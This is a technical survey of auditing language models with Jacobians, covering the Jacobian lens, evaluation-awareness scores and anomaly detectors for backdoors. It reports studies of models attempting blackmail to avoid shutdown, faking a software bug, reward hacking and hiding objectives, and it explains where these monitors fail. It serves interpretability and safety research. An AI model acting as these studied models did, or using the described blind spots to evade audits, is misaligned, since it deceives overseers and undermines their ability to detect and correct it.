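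The singular values also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose the first input normally varies by about 0.01 and the second by about 1. If we measure changes in each input relative to its normal variation, the gains become 0.1 and 1. In general, rescaling replaces $J$ by $D_{\text{out}} J D_{\text{in}}$, where the two diagonal matrices set the units. Unlike a rotation of the axes, this usually changes the singular values.

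A developer can change the singular values without changing the model's behaviour. Just before the unembedding, the last normalisation step multiplies each channel of the residual stream by a learned gain. Halving one channel's gain and doubling the matching column of the unembedding leaves every score the same, but would change singular values measured between the two steps.

In Google's Gemma-4-31B, measuring the Jacobian in the wrong units gives misleading results. The model's final gains are very uneven, shrinking some channels about 30 times more than others. Measured before these gains, the averaged Jacobian seems to have a few directions that account for nearly all the effect, but adding those directions to the model's internal state while it writes has little effect on the text. Including the gains, or ignoring the eight most extreme channels, gives a very different ranking. This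 evidence is informal and comes from one model, but an auditor who finds a dominant direction can easily repeat the check by pushing the internal state along it and seeing whether the output changes.

The best units for the input depend on the audit. Measuring steps relative to normal variation prevents an auditor from overrating changes that never occur in practice, but it also gives almost no weight to directions that ordinary prompts do not use, where a dormant backdoor might lie. How much a model's internal states vary along a direction also doesn't determine that direction's influence. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a leading direction of the mean Jacobian can account for almost none of the variation in those states, or for almost all of it.

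### Measuring output change by KL divergence

Measuring changes in the token scores instead of the final state avoids the problem with the gains, but a large change in the scores can leave the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 0.01 to the score of every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 is a change of length 5 that has no effect on the probabilities. In Gemma's early layers, the leading directions for token scores mostly added a tiny amount of probability to a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the text sample used for comparison.

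A better choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token and the scores change by a small vector $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the next-token distribution, and the Fisher metric uses it to measure length. $\delta^\top F \delta$ is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A change that is the same for every token therefore has length zero.

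Suppose one direction raises the score of a one-in-a-million token by 0.1, and another raises the score of a token with probability one half by 0.01. The first has ten times the effect when measured by ordinary length, but the second has about 2,500 times the effect when measured by KL divergence.

The matrix to analyse is $J_z^\top F J_z$ instead of the usual Gram matrix, where $J_z$ is the Jacobian from the internal state to the scores. Each round of Lanczos needs only one extra step, a multiplication by $F$ between the JVP and the VJP. To estimate the average of this matrix over a dataset, the auditor can sample one token per prompt from the model's own distribution, compute the gradient $g$ of its log-probability with one backward pass, and average $gg^\top$ over the prompts.

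In Gemma, the directions ranked highest by the square root of the KL divergence had recognisable effects. The strongest one in layer 30 roughly separated British narrative prose from business language. Depending on the direction's sign, the model continued the same history of an English village with the lords of a castle or with new homes and businesses.

The Fisher metric has a serious weakness for audits because it gives little weight to tokens that currently have low probability, which usually include the words a backdoor produces. If such a token has a probability of one in a million, raising its score by 10 lifts the probability to about 2 per cent. The small-change formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00005, but the true value is about 0.022. An auditor looking for particular outputs should also measure the effect on their scores directly.

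### Sources of harmless variation

Spectra also differ for reasons unrelated to safety, and an auditor has to allow for these before calling an input or a model abnormal.

**Topic and language.** Ostrow and colleagues used 96 texts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, three kinds of code, mathematics, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, the average spectrum of the individual Jacobians roughly followed a power law, but individual spectra deviated from it and the singular vectors also varied. The plots combine all the topics, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from subject matter.

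**Length.** If a token attends equally to everything before it, each earlier token receives a tenth as much attention when the text is ten times as long. The earlier token's effect on later positions through that attention will tend to shrink too. Ostrow and colleagues cut their texts to 57 tokens for the spectra, and Golden used short phrases, so an auditor working with long documents would need to collect new reference data.

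**Position and first tokens.** In Golden's detached Jacobians, the first token or the start-of-text marker had the largest singular values. The opening tokens often act as attention sinks: later tokens attend to them strongly regardless of their content. For this reason, Ostrow and colleagues left out the first 16 positions when they computed mean Jacobians. Those positions make up 28 per cent of a 57-token text but 1.6 per cent of a 1,000-token one, so if they are included, two datasets can have different averages simply because one contains shorter texts.

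**Layer.** In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was about a million in early layers and between 100 and 1,000 in the middle ones, then rose again towards the end. Most of this comes from the smallest singular values, which matter least to an auditor looking for sensitive directions. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found that, within a layer, attention and the feed-forward network amplify disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the amplification.

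**Model family and training.** The trained OLMo model's effective rank across all layers was about six times Llama's. For 38 of Golden's 100 English phrases, Qwen's secondary output directions included related words in other languages, mostly Chinese, which were largely absent from Llama's. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is therefore a better reference for an audit than a different model of similar size.

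Comparing an input with others on the same topic can make a real anomaly easier to see. Suppose the logarithm of the largest singular value has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all inputs, and the topic averages have a standard deviation of 0.4. Since variances add, the standard deviation within a topic is $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.4^2} = 0.3$. An input that lies 1.0 above the overall average is two standard deviations above it. If the average for its topic equals the overall average, the same input is 3.3 standard deviations above its topic's average.

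## The Jacobian lens: auditing with an averaged Jacobian

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is the most thoroughly tested way of auditing language models with Jacobians from a whole dataset. It uses the mean Jacobian to translate a model's internal state into a list of words, which an auditor can search for signs of deception or awareness of being tested. This output doesn't include singular values, so the lens's successes are only indirect evidence for spectral auditing. But the singular values of the mean Jacobian help explain which parts of a model's computation the lens can show.

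### From an internal state to a list of words

Let $h_t$ be the model's state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $y_{t'}$ be the final-layer state at position $t'$. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations* defines the matrix

$$\bar J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_t}\right),$$

which averages over prompts, over source positions $t$, and over all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it makes of that information in that prompt. Anthropic's researchers wanted only the general tendency, and averaging was their way of isolating it.

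To read an internal state $h$, the lens multiplies it by this matrix, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(\bar J_\ell h)\big).$$

The softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the auditor reads off the top 10 or 25 tokens. Each token's lens vector is its row of $W_U \bar J_\ell$, the direction in the residual stream that, on average, most raises the token's score at the current position or later ones. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the state.

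Suppose the mean Jacobian is the matrix from the two-variable example, and the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The lens vectors are then the rows of the matrix, $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$. The state $(1, 0)$ scores 3 for A and 4 for B, so the lens ranks B first. Decoding the state directly would give 1 for A and 0 for B, which ranks A first. The rankings differ because the lens includes the effect of the later layers, which turn this direction more towards B than A.

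A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the mean Jacobian by the entire state. For normally distributed states, the mean Jacobian equals the best-fitting linear map. This only partly justifies the method, so the case for the lens depends mainly on experiments. In one, Anthropic's researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When they swapped the state's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

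### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens decodes the state with the unembedding alone, which is equivalent to replacing $\bar J_\ell$ with the identity. This works well in late layers, where little computation remains. The tuned lens fits a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It is therefore the best of the three at predicting the next token from any layer, and the Jacobian lens is the worst.

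Predicting the output is the wrong goal for an audit, since the auditor can already see it. *Verbalizable Representations* illustrates this with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated word "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards, and the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in later layers, after meaningless fragments.

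On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens ranked those concepts higher than the other two lenses did, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets. On prompts that require two steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors.

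All three lenses give mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the model. Anthropic's researchers do not know whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to decode what they contain. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the next token. The audits therefore use the layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth, called the middle layers below.

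### Which directions survive the averaging

The singular values of the mean Jacobian enter the lens through its token vectors. If $w$ is a token's unembedding vector and $\bar J_\ell$ has singular values $\sigma_i$ with output directions $u_i$ and input directions $v_i$, Ostrow and colleagues write the lens vector as

$$\bar J_\ell^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot w)\, v_i.$$

In the two-token example, the lens vector for B is $(4.5, 4.5)$ from the first singular direction plus $(-0.5, 0.5)$ from the second. The vector for A is $(1.5, 1.5)$ plus $(1.5, -1.5)$. Both directions contribute equally to A, even though the first singular value is three times the second, because A's unembedding vector lies much closer to the second output direction. But a direction whose singular value is near zero contributes almost nothing to any token's vector, so the lens cannot show it, even if the model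 uses it heavily on individual prompts.

Whether a direction keeps a large gain in the mean depends on more than its strength. The lens averages over target positions as well as contexts, so cancellation can happen in two ways. For a unit direction $v$, Ostrow and colleagues show that

$$\|\bar J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v), \qquad \sigma_1(\bar J_\ell) = \max_{\|v\|=1} \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

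Here $a(v)$ is the average length of the response to $v$ over all contexts and later positions. It reflects how much the response grows through the layers and persists along the text. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is the agreement between inputs described earlier. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$, which also lies between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the response points the same way from one position to the next. Each later singular vector maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

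For example, suppose a direction has an average gain of 10, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.03, which is about what 1,000 unrelated responses would give. Its gain in the mean Jacobian is 10 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.15. A direction that represents the topic of a document might have an average gain of only 1 but coherences of 0.9 and 0.9, so its gain in the mean would be 0.81. The topic direction would rank far above the first in the lens matrix, even though its average gain is ten times smaller. An unsafe computation that depends on particular circumstances could easily resemble the first direction.

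Ostrow and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much context-specific computation remains after averaging. They split each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its own context, and assume that the specific part is typically no larger than the shared one. If the specific responses in two random contexts overlap by at most a fraction $\eta$ of their average squared size, then the averaged specific part is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times as large as the shared part. For example, an overlap of 1 per cent would leave an averaged specific part at most 10 per cent as large as the shared part.

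Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on the 50 leading singular vectors of lenses for four open models. On new text, gain and both kinds of coherence were highest for the first vectors and fell steadily down the ranking. High gain is not unique to the lens, though, because in Qwen3-14B the directions along which internal states vary most had gains as large as those of the lens directions after the first five. The lenses were fitted on one dataset and the tests covered one layer per model, so the pattern could differ with other data or at other layers.

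The lens matrix is a mean Jacobian, so its spectrum can differ greatly from the spectra of the Jacobians for individual prompts. An auditor should not treat it as the spectrum of a typical prompt's Jacobian.

A weighted average can recover some of the effects that an ordinary average cancels. If a direction's effect changes sign at every token, its mean over positions is zero, but multiplying alternate positions by −1 before averaging recovers the full effect. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to a family of lenses with weights $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the distance between source and target and $\omega$ sets the speed of change to which the lens is most sensitive. In small transformers that tracked states rotating at different speeds, varying $\omega$ picked out each state in turn. Ostrow and colleagues also suggest looking for directions with the *lowest* context coherence,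 which may work better than the standard lens for finding rare, conditional behaviour.

Yan and colleagues examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the mean. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest pairs fell into two patterns. In the first, which they call the short horizon, the source and target are the same position or close neighbours. This suggests that the model is preparing its next token. In the second, a single position affects many later ones or is affected by many earlier ones. They associate these positions with a few important concepts.

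Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two patterns and build a lens that shows only concepts by leaving out every pair with the same source and target position. This lowered the average number of final layers that already predicted the next token from 0.94 to 0.63, as intended, but it also lowered the count of expected concepts from 18.7 to 15.0. Using only same-position pairs gave a count of 17.1. They describe the work as unfinished. For now, an auditor who finds "fraud" in a readout has to check whether the model is reasoning about fraud or is about to write the word.

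### The blackmail test

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

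To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, they collected 28 related tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They then removed the state's components along these tokens' lens vectors at every position in the middle layers, and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model stated that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent without the removal. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

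If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the altered runs would be about one in 10,000. However, the researchers may have removed more than awareness of the test. They compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, and their list includes "sham" and "fals", which might also help the model judge whether an action is honest. The altered model's written reasoning supports their interpretation, since it treated the shutdown as real. In most runs the altered model still refused on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

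In this use of the lens, the auditor removes directions the lens supplies and anyone can see how the behaviour changes, so the auditor does not have to guess a hidden intention from a list of words. However, the researchers chose the 28 tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, and an auditor would have to repeat that step for a new scenario.

They also read the lens by hand in several audits of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a real software bug and decided to insert a false one. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. Such transcripts show what the lens can reveal, but not how often the same words appear when a model behaves well.

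### Models with planted flaws

To test the lens on a case with a known answer, Anthropic's researchers used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (reward hacking). They compared four checkpoints: a clean baseline, and the model after it had read synthetic documents describing the cheats, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and after safety training. They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten tokens in the middle layers, at or near the start of the response.

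The baseline showed almost none of these words, while the other three checkpoints showed many, even when the prompt only asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I". It grew during reinforcement learning and shrank after safety training, but did not disappear. No checkpoint showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding, which matches the model's behaviour, since its remaining misconduct was specific to coding.

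However, the words were already common after training on the synthetic documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. The count may therefore partly measure what the model has read about rather than what it is inclined to do. A useful control would be a model trained on similar documents that condemn the cheats or attribute them to other systems.

The second model had a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to believe that the systems scoring its answers have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. The researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at the start of each response. Both words appeared consistently, even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the objective,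 or in the second model when the researchers used the logit lens.

These results are impressive as detection of a known objective but weaker as evidence that the method could discover an unknown one, because the researchers chose the words to match an objective they already knew. An auditor without that knowledge would see 25 tokens at each of about 14 layers, mostly unremarkable ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and would have to notice that "reward" and "bias" did not belong. Comparing the readout with that of a trusted baseline would make this much easier.

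The way developers plant a flaw may also favour the lens. Synthetic documents describe a behaviour in words, and the lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In *AuditBench*, the best tool helped most with models trained on such documents. A model that acquired a flaw only from examples or rewards might have no convenient word for it, so an evaluation of the lens should include both kinds of model.

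### Measuring awareness of being tested

How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

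Anthropic's researchers used the lens to build a score for detecting a model's unspoken awareness. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout, subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "bicycle" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the middle layers. They compared the score with the natural-language autoencoder, another interpretability tool, which turns an internal state into a written description. That tool had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness.

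The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Here the AUC measures agreement between two tools, either of which could be wrong.

Even if every flag were correct, the score would make a poor alarm by itself. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that raised false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary positions would catch about 44 per cent of the 198, or 86 positions, and raise about 4,700 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 50 would be correct. The score is more useful for choosing which transcripts to read first, or for comparing averages.

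Comparisons of average scores gave mostly sensible results. On all six sets of evaluations, the score rose when the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards "test" and fell when they pushed it towards "ordinary conversation". Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the score on all eleven sets, significantly on eight. But of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts, only 10 scored higher on average than real conversations from Anthropic's chat service.

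Donnelly and colleagues tested the lens against a more direct label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's written reasoning. The sign then indicates whether the model has taken a given prompt for a test. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of answers.

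They fitted a lens to the original Qwen model and applied it to the trained model before the sign appeared. They tried 22 ways of turning the readout into a score, including Anthropic's and one with an extended list of words about evaluation and deployment. The table gives the AUC for predicting the sign from the readout just before the model begins its reasoning, where the lens worked best.

| Prompts | Anthropic's score | Extended word list |
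|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The higher median is probably too optimistic, because it comes from the best of 22 scores on the same data. The BBH results are also hard to interpret, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.519 and 0.657.

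Other features of the experiment may have put the lens at a disadvantage. Donnelly and colleagues fitted the lens to the original model, which training then changed. The sign also appears much more often in response to exam-style cues than to suspicious requests. It appeared on 99.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but on only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which is also a test. Words like "fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged blackmail plot better than an exam question, so Anthropic's score may have measured the wrong kind of awareness.

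The extended word list did better than both alternatives. The best of ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal states, reached a median of 0.661. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about internal states, reached 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three approaches is reliable yet. The choice of words and scoring rule moved the median from 0.531 to 0.717, so an auditor should settle both on separate data before looking at the model in question.

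### An automated auditor

Reading the lens by hand is too slow for large audits, so Anthropic's researchers gave it to an AI agent. The agent received six transcripts produced by Opus 4.6 and 18 claims to judge about the model's internal reasoning. It could request the top 25 tokens at any position, from one middle layer. A second model graded each verdict out of ten, with up to five points each for the answer and the quality of the evidence. In four of the six cases, the agent did about as well with the lens as with natural-language autoencoders. In one of these, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of 491 for a sum, and the model corrected the error without mentioning it.

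In the other two cases the lens did much worse. In one, the transcript described a reward for even numbers, then the user asked for an odd number and the model answered 42. One claim was about whether the model noticed that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent judged too ambiguous. The average score for this case was 4.5, against 10.0 with the autoencoders. A list of words does not show how the concepts relate, so "reward" could mean that the model is pursuing a reward or only that it has read about one.

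In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points, and the case averaged 6.0 against 9.9. But the answers treated as correct had come from work with the autoencoders, so this test cannot show whether the lens missed something real or the autoencoder described something that was not there. With only six transcripts, one such dispute has a large effect on the overall comparison.

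### Concepts and behaviour that the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name a concept directly only if the vocabulary contains a single token for it. "Blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A human reader may guess the full word from such a fragment, but a search using a fixed word list will miss the concept unless the list includes the fragment.

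*Verbalizable Representations* describes two extensions. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, a language model writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The word's vector is the average internal state at those points, adjusted for how states usually vary. The template lens found concepts of up to four tokens about as reliably as single-token ones, whereas the ordinary lens got much worse as concepts grew longer. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, because its vectors come from correlations rather than derivatives.

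The oracle lens uses two additional trained models to produce short phrases. On the blackmail transcript, it returned "blackmail him by revealing", which shows how the concepts are related as well as what they are. The oracle lens takes far more work to build than the ordinary lens, and training a model to write descriptions brings back some risk that it will invent them.

Developers can also change the readout by training. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when a user interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were more common in the readout, and the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens vectors for 176 related tokens raised the score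 back to 0.22. The words and the behaviour changed together, which is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. A developer who wanted to pass an audit might try to train in the words without the behaviour, which would be a much harder test of the lens.

The most serious gap is in behaviour that a model carries out automatically. Combinations of a few lens vectors account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in internal states. This small part matters a great deal when a model reasons in several steps, but much less for routine tasks. On 90 two-step questions, swapping only this part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, while swapping everything else did so in 28 per cent. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and a question, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions at the words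 of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Anthropic's researchers therefore warn that misbehaviour could bypass the lens if training has reinforced it enough to make it automatic. A backdoor that responds automatically to its trigger might never produce a suspicious word in the readout, so the auditor would need a method that can detect unusual computation without having to name it.

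## Flagging single inputs by comparison with a reference set

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how a model processes a new input with how it processes a set of trusted inputs. With Jacobians, this means finding the directions to which the model is sensitive on the trusted set, then measuring how much of its sensitivity on the new input lies in other directions. Researchers have tested such scores mainly on image classifiers, using derivatives with respect to the weights. In 2026 a related method detected backdoor triggers almost perfectly in two small language models, although it took many seconds per input.

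### The part of a Jacobian outside the reference subspace

Let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the mean Gram matrix over the reference set. For a new input with Jacobian $J$, the score is

$$s = \|J(I - V_kV_k^\top)\|_F^2 = \|J\|_F^2 - \|JV_k\|_F^2.$$

The first term on the right is the total squared gain, and the second is the part along the $k$ familiar directions. Dividing $s$ by $\|J\|_F^2$ gives the share of the squared gain that lies in unfamiliar directions.

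For example, suppose every reference input has the Jacobian $A$ from the two-variable example, and $k = 1$. The familiar direction is then $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Let $B$ be $A$ with −5 in place of 5, and compare three new inputs whose Jacobians are $A$, $B$ and $3A$.

| Jacobian | Largest singular value | Total squared gain | Squared gain outside | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 6.71 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
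| $B$ | 6.71 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| $3A$ | 20.12 | 450 | 45 | 10% |

The norm and the largest singular value are the same for $A$ and $B$, even though $B$ responds most strongly to a change that hardly affects the reference inputs. Both measures would flag $3A$, which just responds more strongly to the usual directions. The unnormalised score is 45 for both $B$ and $3A$, so the auditor also needs the share to tell them apart.

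Like the mean Gram matrix, the score ignores the output side, so it cannot distinguish $-A$ from $A$. It also misses any abnormal computation that uses only familiar directions.

The score for a middle-layer Jacobian takes little compute. If $u$ is a vector of random signs and $g = J^\top u$, then the expected value of $\|g\|^2 - \|V_k^\top g\|^2$ is $s$. Eight such VJPs estimate the total gain to within about 7 per cent if the effective rank is 50. Checking one position takes about 45 milliseconds, based on the earlier estimate of 5 milliseconds per pass for a model with 8 billion parameters and a 128-token prompt.

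To set a threshold, the auditor should score trusted inputs that were not used to compute $V_k$. The subspace fits its reference inputs better than new ones, so a threshold based on the reference inputs' scores would cause too many false alarms. The trusted inputs should also resemble the new ones in topic and length, since harmless differences in either change the Jacobian.

### Local ensembles and SCOD

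The published versions of this score use the parameter Jacobian. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) aimed to find predictions that the training data do not determine. If a network's weights can be changed so that its prediction for a new input changes but its training loss does not rise, then different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, and the one the network gives is arbitrary.

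They used Lanczos to find the $m$ leading eigenvectors of the loss Hessian, which are the weight directions along which the training loss curves most. If these are the columns of $U$, and $g$ is the gradient of the new prediction with respect to the weights, the score is

$$\|(I - UU^\top)\,g\|.$$

To first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the weights move randomly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A check on four small datasets used 20 networks per dataset, trained from different random seeds. The correlation between the score and the disagreement among the networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

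Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the sharp cut-off after $m$ eigenvectors with a gradual one. Their method, SCOD, uses the Fisher matrix with respect to the weights, which measures how far a small weight change moves the output distribution. Let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its average over the training data, and write the new input's own Fisher matrix as $LL^\top$. The score is then proportional to

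$$\|L\|_F^2 - \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + c}\,\|u_i^\top L\|^2,$$

where the constant $c$ is smaller for larger training sets. A direction with $\lambda_i = 9c$ loses 90 per cent of its contribution, and one with $\lambda_i = c/9$ loses only 10 per cent. Leaving out the small eigenvalues can only raise the score, so the approximation errs on the side of caution. A one-pass sketch of about $6k$ vectors is enough to find $k$ eigenvectors.

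Across six tasks, SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five separately trained networks at recognising foreign inputs. The simplest alternative, the entropy of the classifier's output, also did quite well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, entropy beat SCOD until Sharma and colleagues restricted SCOD's calculation to the last layers. They suspect that the early layers learn features that suit most natural images, so the derivatives for those layers are little help in recognising foreign ones.

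### Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty

Both methods store $k$ vectors that each have one entry per weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 such vectors take 3.2 terabytes in single precision. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduced the storage by compressing each vector as soon as Lanczos produces it:

1. Choose a random matrix $S$ that compresses a vector of $p$ numbers, one per weight, to $s$ numbers and approximately preserves lengths and angles.
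2. Run Lanczos on the Gauss–Newton matrix of the training data without reorthogonalisation, keeping only the three latest vectors at full length.
3. Multiply each Lanczos vector by $S$ and store the result.
4. After $k$ steps, orthogonalise the stored vectors to get a matrix $U_S$.
5. For a new input with parameter Jacobian $J$, compute

$$\mathrm{SLU} = \|J\|_F^2 - \|U_S^\top (S J^\top)\|_F^2.$$

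Ordinary reorthogonalisation needs the full-length vectors, which are gone by step 4. Miani and colleagues prove that orthogonalising the compressed vectors works nearly as well. If the network has one output and an error of $\varepsilon$ in the score is acceptable, the memory for the subspace falls from order $pk$ to order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With $k$ = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes. Building the subspace for the 8-billion-parameter model would still take about 128 gigabytes of working memory to hold a few full-length vectors.

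The experiments gave every method the same memory, three times the size of the network, and measured how well each separated familiar from unfamiliar images. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for local ensembles. For a larger network with 200 million parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.37 for photographs of odometers to 0.83 for photographs of volcanoes, both classes held out from training.

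The method failed on a network trained on digits and tested on clothing. Its AUC was 0.26, so the score usually ranked clothing as more normal than digits. A cruder method that keeps one number per weight reached 0.94. The method may have failed because its score is unnormalised. If the network's gradients are small on clothing, the score will be low even when they point in unfamiliar directions.

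There seems to be no published test of local ensembles, SCOD or Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty on a language model. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) warns that Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty needs more computation as the number of outputs grows, which can slow down generative models. A language model has one output per vocabulary token at every position. An auditor could avoid this problem by differentiating only the log-probability of the answer the model gave.

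### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a method that does work on language models. To judge whether a new input shares an internal mechanism with trusted ones, it tests whether their losses rise and fall together as the weights change:

1. Run the model on all the inputs and record its own output for each, so that no correct answers are necessary.
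2. Starting from the trained weights, take 1,000 or more small random steps. Each combines noise with a gradient step that keeps the loss low on a separate batch of trusted data, and a pull back towards the trained weights.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every recorded output.
4. Correlate the new input's sequence of losses with that of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

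The method never computes a Jacobian, but gradients explain what it measures. To first order, the covariance between the losses on two inputs with gradients $g$ and $g'$ is

$$g^\top \Sigma\, g', \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the loss Hessian on trusted data, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the random steps. SCOD uses a similar matrix to measure the length of a new gradient. Functional attribution measures its angle to the trusted gradients, so the length cancels.

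Suppose $H$ has eigenvalues 9 and 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The weights in $\Sigma$ are then 0.1 and 1. If a trusted input has gradient $(1, 0)$, a normal input with gradient $(1, 0.1)$ has a correlation of 0.95 with it, and a backdoored input with gradient $(0.2, 1)$ has a correlation of 0.06.

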